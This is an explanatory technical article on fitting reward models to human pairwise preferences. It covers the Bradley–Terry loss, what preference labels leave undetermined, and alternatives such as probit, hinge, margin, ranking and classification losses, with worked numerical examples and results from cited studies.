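# Training reward models on human preference data: loss functions and whether learned preferences yield distinct policy behaviour

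## How do human comparisons become a reward that trains an agent?

Preference-based reward learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. A computer fits a reward model, a function that gives each moment of behaviour a number, to many such choices. The agent then learns by trial and error to maximise its total. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also counts learning from numerical scores, corrections and advice in ordinary language as RLHF.

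In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may score well without doing what people want. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only by camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. People can sometimes demonstrate a task instead, but this is hard when the robot has many joints and a non-human shape. They also can't score every step, because training can take thousands of hours of experience.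 Comparing two clips is much easier, because people only need to recognise better behaviour when they see it.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a landing craft, its position, speed and tilt), takes an action (fires an engine) and passes to the next state. The policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, nowadays usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities for the possible actions. A trajectory is a recorded run of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one. The reward function r attaches a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory τ is the sum of those numbers:

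R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a stand for the state and the action at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Training gradually changes the policy to increase its average return.

When nobody has written the reward function r, the pipeline has to learn one from comparisons. The agent, which at first acts at random, produces trajectories, and the computer stores them without rewards. It then shows pairs of them to an annotator, who says which of the two is better. Most systems record this preference label as 1 if the annotator chose the first trajectory and 0 if the annotator chose the second. Christiano and colleagues also let annotators declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each trajectory, or say that they could not tell, which excluded the pair from the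 data. The computer then fits a reward model to the labels, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's output, exactly as it would on a reward that a designer had written.

### From a choice to a loss

An annotator judges a whole clip, whereas the reward model must give a number to every step in it. The return connects the two. Add up the rewards that the model gives to the steps of the first trajectory, do the same for the second, subtract, and call the result Δ. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of taste tests, turns this difference into a probability:

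P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The function on the right is the logistic function. It equals one half when the two returns are equal and approaches 1 as the first return increases relative to the second. Christiano and colleagues liken it to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. They summed the rewards in each clip without discounting, which assumes that the annotator does not care when something good happens in the clip.

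Suppose the reward model gives the first trajectory a return of 3 and the second a return of 1. Then Δ = 2, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. If the annotator chose the first trajectory, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. Had the annotator chosen the second, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.12, and the loss would have been 2.13. A model that gave both trajectories the same return would lose 0.69 either way. With y for the label, one line covers both cases:

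loss = −y·ln P − (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the average loss over all labelled pairs. With cross-entropy, the standard choice among several possible losses, this is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the reward function, among those the model can express, that makes the annotator's choices most probable. The loss depends only on the difference Δ, so it doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards.

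### Origins

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in 1929, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a very similar one in 1927. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to give them two samples at a time. In an example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. Pooled, the three diets received 8, 12 and 10 votes, which looks like near indifference even though the judges had disagreed.

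According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) and tried it in two case studies. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues sorted the existing methods by what they learned from the comparisons: a policy directly, a model of which trajectory the expert would prefer, or a numerical utility function. Reward models belong to the third group. The problems were still small. One line of work that Christiano and colleagues built on handled continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features.

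Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep neural networks. While the agent acted and trained on the current reward model, people compared clips of one to two seconds, and the reward model kept updating on their answers. For robotics tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari games, it was an image-processing network that took in the last four screens, with the score blacked out. The team averaged several such networks, usually three, and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate, however obvious the choice.

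In the main experiments, the true reward for each task was known but hidden from the agent, and was used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic labels, which a program produces from the true reward, except on a four-legged walker task called Ant. There, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the annotators had instructions to favour a robot that stood upright. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were more mixed. The agent learned something in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Annotators took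 three to five seconds per pair, and no experiment needed more than about five hours of human time.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the annotators worked from written criteria. For the one-legged robot Hopper, they were told to favour movement to the right and to break ties by height. The benchmark experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody had already spelled out. The researchers also trained three behaviours for which no reward existed, which is closer to a real use, and gave the feedback themselves. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, a two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The evidence of success in these three cases was video of the agents.

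*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, a 2026 robotics paper, notes that most research in this field still uses a known reward instead of human labels because the labels are expensive.

Developers train language models the same way. An annotator compares two answers to one prompt, and a reward model learns from the choice. The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single score. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the logistic function of the difference in scores, as Lambert derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

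### Features or raw states, one fit or many

Builders of a reward model must decide what it takes as input. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a study from Sony AI, used both of the common designs. In Lunar Lander, where a craft must touch down between two flags, their reward is linear, a weighted sum of eight features that people chose in advance:

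r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₈f₈

Only the eight weights are unknown. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is too, so Δ depends only on how the two trajectories differ in their feature totals, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. The researchers had 148 labelled pairs from one person. Anyone can read the reward's priorities from the fitted weights, such as how heavily it penalises a crash. However, a linear model cannot represent a preference about anything outside its features, and Muslimani and colleagues assume that their eight are enough.

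For Hopper and for Reacher, a jointed arm that must touch a target, the same researchers used a neural network that maps the raw state and action to a reward. The network needs no hand-made features, but it has far more parameters to learn. They had an average of 5,700 pairs per annotator for Hopper and 9,900 for Reacher, which they made by converting people's numerical ratings into comparisons.

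A neural reward can also take strange values in states that the labelled clips hardly cover. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a toy two-room world where the agent should stay in one room. The labelled data contained little from the other room, and single networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there. Some new agents trained on such a reward earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed the problem in that world.

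The other decision is when to fit the reward model. One can fit it once, on stored trajectories, and leave it fixed while the policy trains. Muslimani and colleagues do this, which suits their purpose because two losses can then use identical labels. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same order for robots and adds the learned reward to an ordinary task reward before training the policy. Alternatively, one can keep collecting labels on the agent's current behaviour and refit the reward model as the agent improves. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected labels only at the start of training, performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on without end. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy maximised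 that part. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that newer workflows for training language models also refit the reward model repeatedly.

### What "the preference was learned" can mean

When researchers report that a reward model has learned someone's preferences, they may mean any of three results, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest claim about a reward model is that it fits the labels, meaning that on the training pairs it gives the higher return to the trajectory the annotator chose. A large network can do this by memorising the pairs. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels when training each network and adjusted the regularisation to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

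A more demanding test is whether the model ranks new pairs correctly. The usual measure is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred item gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5. Accuracy varies with the behaviour being judged. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) compared three reward models for robots with human rankings of new runs and found an accuracy of only 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, the most delicate task. Accuracy also varies with the source of the pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other pairs may mislead, because the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs while the agent trains.

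The person presumably wanted a policy they would choose. Wirth and colleagues define the field's goal this way, as finding the policy most consistent with the expert's preferences. Ranking trajectories correctly does not guarantee such a policy because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, the reward model is fitted to compare trajectories but then used to train an agent. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that, for language models, two reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters ranked answers about equally well, but the larger one trained notably better policies. To fully capture a preference, a reward model has to rank new behaviour as the person would and also train a policy the person would choose.

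An agent can behave well even if its reward model is poor at training other agents. McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, while its reward model was still learning from synthetic labels, then froze the reward and used it to train fresh agents from scratch. The more the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, the better it ran and the worse the fresh agents did. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model gets little data that would help it guide a beginner. They did not see the effect in their toy environments, so it may not be general. Where it does occur, they argue, the procedure has produced a policy from preferences without really learning a reward.

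## What does the standard loss learn, and what does it leave undetermined?

When a reward model is trained with cross-entropy, each label pushes the return difference Δ up or down. The size of that push explains how large the model's rewards become and which features of the reward remain undetermined no matter how many labels people supply.

### How hard each label pulls

When the annotator chose the first trajectory, the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − P). When the annotator chose the second, the derivative is P. The label y is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a single formula gives both derivatives:

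d(loss)/dΔ = P − y

Training moves Δ against the derivative, so Δ rises when the annotator prefers the first trajectory and falls when they prefer the second. The size of the derivative is the probability the model gave to the trajectory the annotator did not choose. With Δ = 2 and P = 0.88, it is 0.12 if the annotator chose the first trajectory and 0.88 if they chose the second.

Now suppose that Δ = 10 and the annotator chose the second trajectory. The push is 0.99995, and it stays close to 1 however much larger Δ becomes. The loss on that pair is about 10 and grows with Δ without limit. The strong push is useful when the model is wrong, because it keeps correcting the model. But if the label is a slip, or rests on something the reward model cannot represent, the push still continues for as long as training lasts, and other labels have to outweigh it. Muslimani and colleagues saw this happen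 in their racing experiments.

Training changes Δ by changing the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss for each parameter is the prediction error, P − y, multiplied by the rate at which Δ changes with that parameter. In a linear reward, the rate for each feature's weight is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for that feature. If two pairs have the same prediction error, but the trajectories differ by 10 in some feature in the first pair and by 1 in the second, the first pair's gradient for that feature's weight is ten times as large.

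In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in reward models for language. These models compute a score from an internal representation of the answer, which is a list of numbers. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, updates were larger when the two representations were further apart. On a benchmark of labelled answer pairs, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and received the weakest updates. A correct solution may differ from a faulty one by a single step, whereas a refusal usually looks very different from a harmful answer. Rescaling each pair's loss to offset the distance improved results on the reasoning pairs by over 5%. The standard loss therefore makes the model learn more slowly from pairs of similar answers, even when the preference is just as clear.

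### Where the scale comes from

A fit settles where the pushes balance. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and eight prefer A. Eight labels push Δ up with strength 1 − P, and two push it down with strength P. They balance when 8(1 − P) = 2P, so P = 0.8. Inverting the logistic function gives

Δ = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If only six of the ten prefer A, the best Δ is ln 1.5, about 0.41. If nine do, it is ln 9, about 2.20. If all ten do, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows but never reaches zero. The loss per label is 0.22 at Δ = 1.39, 0.007 at Δ = 5 and 0.00005 at Δ = 10. Δ therefore keeps growing, ever more slowly, until training stops.

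Real datasets rarely contain ten votes on one pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that each answer in language-model data typically appears in only one comparison. The model has to combine evidence from different pairs through its shared parameters. With a linear reward, if some set of weights orders every training pair as the annotators did, doubling those weights doubles every Δ and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. If no set of weights can match all the labels, the conflicting labels usually keep the weights finite.

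The scale of the learned reward therefore reflects how consistent the labels are, given the model's features. It shrinks when annotators are careless or disagree with one another, or when the features miss what annotators were looking at. High consistency is also ambiguous, since people may agree because a difference matters greatly to them or because it is easy to see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that multiplying the reward has the same effect on the assumed choices as changing how random they are. Two people with identical priorities, one attentive and one tired, would yield rewards that differ only in size.

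When nearly all the labels agree, the final size also depends on how the engineers ran the training. Muslimani and colleagues stopped after 50 passes over the data without improvement. They also limited each learned weight to between 0 and 15 in the racing game and between −200 and 200 in Lunar Lander. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that the most common practice for language models is to make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

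Even without such limits, large differences are hard to estimate accurately from preference data. Sun and colleagues show that the same error in the estimated probability causes a larger error in Δ as the probability nears 0 or 1. Mistaking 50% for 50.5% changes Δ by only 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it by 0.70. They conclude that people should compare items of fairly similar quality.

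### Changes to the reward that labels cannot reveal

If two reward functions give the same Δ for every pair that an annotator could see, they give every possible label the same probability, and no amount of data can tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards different kinds of data cannot rule out, assuming unlimited data and an annotator whose choices exactly follow the assumed choice model. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that remain possible have the same optimal policies, meaning the policies with the highest average return.

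The simplest change is to add a constant to the reward. This is harmless when a reward model scores whole answers to a prompt, because the best answer stays the best. If the model scores steps, the length of the trajectories matters. Adding 0.1 to every step raises the undiscounted return of any 100-step trajectory by 10, so Δ between two of them stays the same. But the return of a 150-step trajectory rises by 15, so Δ between it and a 100-step trajectory shifts by 5 in favour of the longer one, which turns an even choice into a 99.3% preference. Comparisons can therefore determine the constant only if the trajectories differ in length.

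Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the optimal policy when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a target should hurry. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it gain 1 point per step, so it should never arrive. Labels comparing equally long clips from before arrival fit both rewards equally well.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with synthetic labels. They used each learned function both as a reward to accumulate over time and as a direct guide, with the agent always taking the highest-valued action. A constant cannot affect the direct guide, because it raises the value of every action equally. When the function is used as a reward, an agent that gains reward from a loop has no reason to finish, and one that loses reward on every loop will end the episode even when it should carry on. The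 researchers predicted which method would do better from whether the task called for finishing and whether the agent could collect a positive total by going round in a loop. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction held in 73 of those.

One remedy is to make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another is to let clips run past the end of an episode into a final state where every further step earns zero reward, which sets a reference level. Knox and colleagues found that this second remedy helps but often leaves some arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

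**Potential-based shaping** is a subtler change. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to every reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s. For a landing craft, Φ might be minus the distance to the pad, so that the craft earns extra for approaching and loses it again for drifting away. Along a trajectory, the potential of every intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus. After n steps only the two ends remain:

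R′(τ) = R(τ) + γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) disappears if the trajectory ends in a terminal state, whose potential is zero by definition, or if it goes on forever with γ below 1. The return then changes only by −Φ(s₀). Since the policy doesn't affect its starting state, shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

For shaping to cancel out of Δ as well, both trajectories must run to the end and start in states with the same potential. An earlier paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), proved the corresponding result for average returns over endless trajectories: every possible shaping preserves the order of two sets of behaviour if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states. Short clips usually break these conditions. If we ignore the discount, a clip in which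 the craft moves from 10 to 6 metres from the pad gains 4 from the shaping above, and one in which it drifts from 6 to 10 metres loses 4. Δ shifts by 8, so labels on such clips can reveal the shaping.

Clips can therefore carry more information about the reward than whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between clips of every length would determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its scale and the constant. But their proof relies on comparisons that nobody collects, such as a single step against no steps. Comparisons between whole trajectories can't rule out shaping if all starting states have the same potential, and they don't determine the reward of any step the agent cannot reach. Neither ambiguity affects the optimal policy in that environment. In tests on generated labels, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022)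 found that longer clips cover more steps but seem to give information that is harder to use.

These results depend on annotators making mistakes at the assumed rate. A person who always picks the trajectory with the higher return reveals only the order of the returns, whereas a person who errs more often on close calls also reveals how far apart they are. Perfect labels therefore never determine the scale of the reward, and in some tasks they leave more than that undetermined. In a one-step task, for example, a safe action might always earn 1, while a risky action earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better on average, at 1.5. If the 3 were lowered to 1.5, the risky action would average 0.75 and the safe one would be better. Perfect comparisons between outcomes cannot reveal this change, because the three outcomes keep their order. Perfect comparisons between gambles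 would show which action is better, because the person would have to weigh the chances.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for language only needs to put answers in the correct order. The correct order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for tasks like the risky one, where the agent chooses an action and chance decides the outcome.

The reward of unreachable steps matters if the agent moves to another environment. A step that was impossible during training may be possible there, and its reward depends on how the reward model happens to extrapolate. A reward that is good enough in the simulator where people judged the behaviour is therefore not guaranteed to work on a real robot.

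### What the loss recovers when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false

The Bradley–Terry model requires the odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 4 to 1, and B to C by 4 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If only 80% actually prefer A to C, no set of scores can reproduce all three preference rates, even with unlimited data.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected cross-entropy loss is, apart from a constant, a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This divergence measures how far the two probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Minimising the loss therefore gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true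 probabilities, but which model is closest depends on which comparisons people made.

In the example, if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.97, 0 and −0.97. The model then predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C, although the true figure is 80% for each pair. If A and C appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the scores shrink to about 0.73, 0 and −0.73. The difference between A and B falls by a quarter, even though people's preferences are the same.

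The learned scores preserve the order of preferences here, but they don't always. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, all three get the same score. If A and B are compared more often than the other pairs, A gets the highest score, even though most people prefer C to A.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They built one dataset that satisfied the Bradley–Terry assumption and another that violated it but had the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target on both datasets. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held but was still 6.6 points when it did not. More data brings the model closer to the best Bradley–Terry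 approximation but can't remove that approximation's error.

They also give a sufficient condition for the assumption to hold, which is that the preferred and rejected answers to a given prompt come from two independent sources. They treat it as a warning sign when writers produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because this clearly violates the condition.

Gaps in the comparisons can leave rewards undetermined even when the assumption is true. If two groups of items are never compared with each other, and the model has no shared features to link them, every score in one group could rise by the same amount without affecting the loss. Pukdee and colleagues measure this risk with a quantity they call connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree substantially on the test items. They trained reward models on four public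 datasets and tested them all on answers to general instructions. The two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and models trained on them reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third dataset had the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on data from the same source as the test set reached 82%, with lower connectivity than the third but larger differences between the learned scores.

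### Why scale matters when some terms are fixed

The scale of a learned reward matters when engineers add it to terms whose size they have already chosen. When the learned reward is the only term, multiplying it by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Take a delivery robot with two features, the number of parcels it delivers and the damage it causes. The weight w on parcels is learned, and the weight on damage is fixed at 1:

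reward = w × parcels − damage

Suppose the reward is w per parcel delivered minus 1 per unit of damage. A fast policy delivers 10 parcels and causes 6 units of damage, for a return of 10w − 6. A careful policy delivers 4 parcels and causes 2 units, for a return of 4w − 2. The fast policy is better when w is above 2/3. At w = 0.5 the returns are −1 and 0, so the careful policy is better. Multiplying the whole reward by 10 changes the returns to −10 and 0, and the careful policy is still better. Doubling only w changes the original returns to 4 and 2, so the fast policy becomes better.

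Now suppose the engineers learn w from pairs of clips that show no damage and differ by one parcel. All the annotators prefer more parcels, but they sometimes miscount. If eight in ten choose the clip with more parcels, w is ln 4, or 1.39, and the robot learns the fast policy. If the video is blurred and only six in ten choose that clip, w is 0.41 and the robot learns the careful policy. Both rewards rank the clips identically, and no annotator expressed a view about damage. The difference in behaviour comes entirely from video quality. If every annotator chooses correctly, w grows until training stops or w reaches a limit. With a limit of 15, the robot would accept almost 15 units of damage to deliver one more parcel.

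Muslimani and colleagues built their racing rewards in this form. They learned one or two weights and fixed the rest, so the sizes of the learned weights strongly affect how their agents drive.

The engineers could instead learn both weights by asking annotators to choose between clips with more parcels and clips with less damage. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and become less attentive, both learned weights shrink in the same proportion. An attentive group might yield weights of 3 and 2, and a tired group weights of 1.5 and 1. These two rewards have the same optimal policies because the first is twice the second.

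Some learning algorithms add a fixed term to the reward. Soft actor-critic, which Muslimani and colleagues used to train the landing craft, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Skalse and colleagues show that multiplying the whole reward does change such policies, unless the bonus is multiplied by the same factor. In a one-step task with rewards of 1 and 0 and a bonus of weight 1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 5 raises this to 99.3%.

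## Which other loss functions are used, and what does each change?

Some alternatives to cross-entropy keep the return difference Δ and change only how it is penalised. Others require a different kind of label, such as a ranked list or a rating of a single clip. All of them score a trajectory by its return, whereas regret-based models of choice replace the return with regret. In the formulas below, the annotator chose the first trajectory of the pair, so a positive Δ matches the label.

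### The probit loss

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about how annotators err. Suppose an annotator perceives each item's true value plus a random error, and picks the one that seems better. Sun and colleagues show that if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If the difference has a normal distribution with variance 1, the chance of choosing the first item is

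P(first preferred) = Φ(Δ)

where Φ(Δ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below Δ. This is Thurstone's model, and the probit loss is −ln Φ(Δ). It uses the same binary labels as cross-entropy and has no extra place for ties or strength of preference.

For most labels, the probit and logistic losses differ mainly in the scale of Δ. In the earlier example, where eight of ten annotators preferred A to B, the best Δ is 0.84 under probit and 1.39 under logistic. When 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the predicted share that prefers A to C is 95% under probit and 94% under logistic.

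The probit and logistic cross-entropy losses treat gross errors very differently. At Δ = −10, where the model strongly favours the trajectory that the annotator rejected, the probit loss has a gradient with respect to Δ of magnitude about 10, whereas the cross-entropy gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The difference in scale explains only a small part of this gap, since one probit unit is worth roughly 1.7 logistic units. Probit is therefore a poor choice when some labels are careless slips. Sun and colleagues give better empirical fit and mathematical convenience as the reasons for using the logistic version.

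### Margins and strength of preference

The hinge loss stops penalising a pair once the model separates the two trajectories by a fixed margin m:

loss = max(0, m − Δ)

Under the hinge loss, the gradient for each label has size 1 below the margin m and is zero above it. Suppose m = 1 and eight of the ten annotators preferred A. Raising Δ towards 1 lowers the loss on eight labels and raises it on two, so training increases Δ. Past 1, the loss on the eight labels stays at zero while the loss on the other two keeps rising, so training reduces Δ. The best Δ is therefore exactly 1, and it would be the same if six or nine of the ten had preferred A. If a tie is counted as half a vote each way, every Δ from −1 to 1 gives the same loss.

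The hinge loss thus keeps the majority's choice and discards the size of the majority. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, the weight on parcels would no longer shrink when the video is blurred, but its value of 1 would depend on the margin the engineer picked.

Annotators can also report how much better one item is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected such labels for pairs of language-model answers. Annotators had to choose a side, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, and then called the winner slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3). The team tried two ways of using this number, with σ for the logistic function:

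margin loss = −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m · ln σ(Δ)

Suppose the label is "much better" and Δ has already reached 3. The gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to Δ then has a magnitude of only 0.05. For the margin loss the magnitude is still 0.5, so it widens the gap further. For the scaled loss it is 0.14, the same as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with known winners. Plain cross-entropy and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. This is a small gain on one benchmark, and the training data was unusually clean. The team averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped 10% of the tasks because even those three were far apart. They dropped another 22% because the average rounded to zero,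 which left no near-ties in the training data.

Adding a margin to the loss can improve accuracy on some kinds of pair and reduce it on others. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports RewardBench results for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs. Adding a margin raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 58.4 to 72.7 but lowered accuracy on safety pairs from 66.2 to 56.8. The average rose from 64.2 to 66.1.

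The same results include label smoothing, which keeps cross-entropy but replaces each label of 1 with a value such as 0.9. At 0.9, Δ stops growing at ln 9, or 2.20, even when every annotator agrees. Smoothing raised the average from 68.2 to 70.6 with 400,000 pairs but lowered it from 64.2 to 61.1 with 40,000.

### Ranked lists

An annotator who has watched several clips can rank them all. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best clip, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of each pick is proportional to e raised to the clip's return. For three clips,

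P(A, then B, then C) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)) × e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(C))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the returns are 2, 1 and 0, the first factor is 0.67 and the second is 0.73. The ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. The reverse ranking has a probability of 0.024 and a loss of 3.72. With only two clips, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

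Engineers can also break the ranking into its three pairs and add up their ordinary cross-entropy losses, which total 0.75 here. This treats the three pairs as separate evidence, although "A over B" and "B over C" already imply "A over C". Neither version uses strength of preference, and a strict ranking does not allow ties.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared these options on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, provided the labels by judging how far the task had progressed in still images. In each of 182 rounds, it answered four queries, each about a pair of images or a group of three, four or five. The table gives the final policies' average success rate over five runs, using groups of four for the ranked lists.

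| Training signal | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, Plackett–Luce loss | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of four images contains six pairs, so the first two methods received six times as many comparisons as the third. Even so, they did no better on the drawer task, and their lead on the other tasks was small relative to standard errors of up to 20 points. Before correction for multiple tests, the Plackett–Luce loss and rankings broken into pairs differed significantly only on the button task with groups of five, where the success rates were 26% and 7% (p = 0.045). After correction, that difference was not significant (p = 0.405).

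Rankings could still reduce the number of queries needed. When Katkuri and colleagues asked for a single ranking of three images per round, the Plackett–Luce policies opened the drawer 49% of the time after 182 queries, though individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. Policies trained on single pairs opened it 89% of the time after 728 queries. These results don't show whether people can rank five clips as reliably as they compare two.

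### Classifying winners and losers

Sun and colleagues removed the comparison from the loss altogether. Each labelled pair yields two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and the model learns to predict from an item alone whether it won:

loss = −ln σ(s(winner)) − ln(1 − σ(s(loser)))

The score s then serves as the reward. Any standard classifier can learn it, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that scores both items with the same function and subtracts one score from the other.

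In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored that answer with a stronger "golden" reward model, which had also supplied the training labels. Classification did better overall. Cross-entropy on Δ did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as the error rate rose towards 38%. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reports the same general advantage for classification on two more datasets. Classification had this advantage even though the researchers generated the wrong labels with the logistic formula, which made the Bradley–Terry assumption true throughout. They argue that an item's chance of winning is a less noisy target than the outcome of a particular match because it is an average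 over opponents.

This average is also the method's weakness, because whether a trajectory wins depends on what it is compared with. Suppose landing X has a return of 1 and is compared only with crashes, which have a return of −1, while landing Y has a return of 2 and is compared only with excellent landings, which have a return of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X wins 88% of its comparisons and Y wins 27%. The classification loss then gives X a score of 2 and Y a score of −1, although Y is the better landing. The Bradley–Terry loss would only set X's score 2 above the crashes and Y's score 1 below the excellent landings. A few comparisons between the two groups would then put X and Y in the right order.

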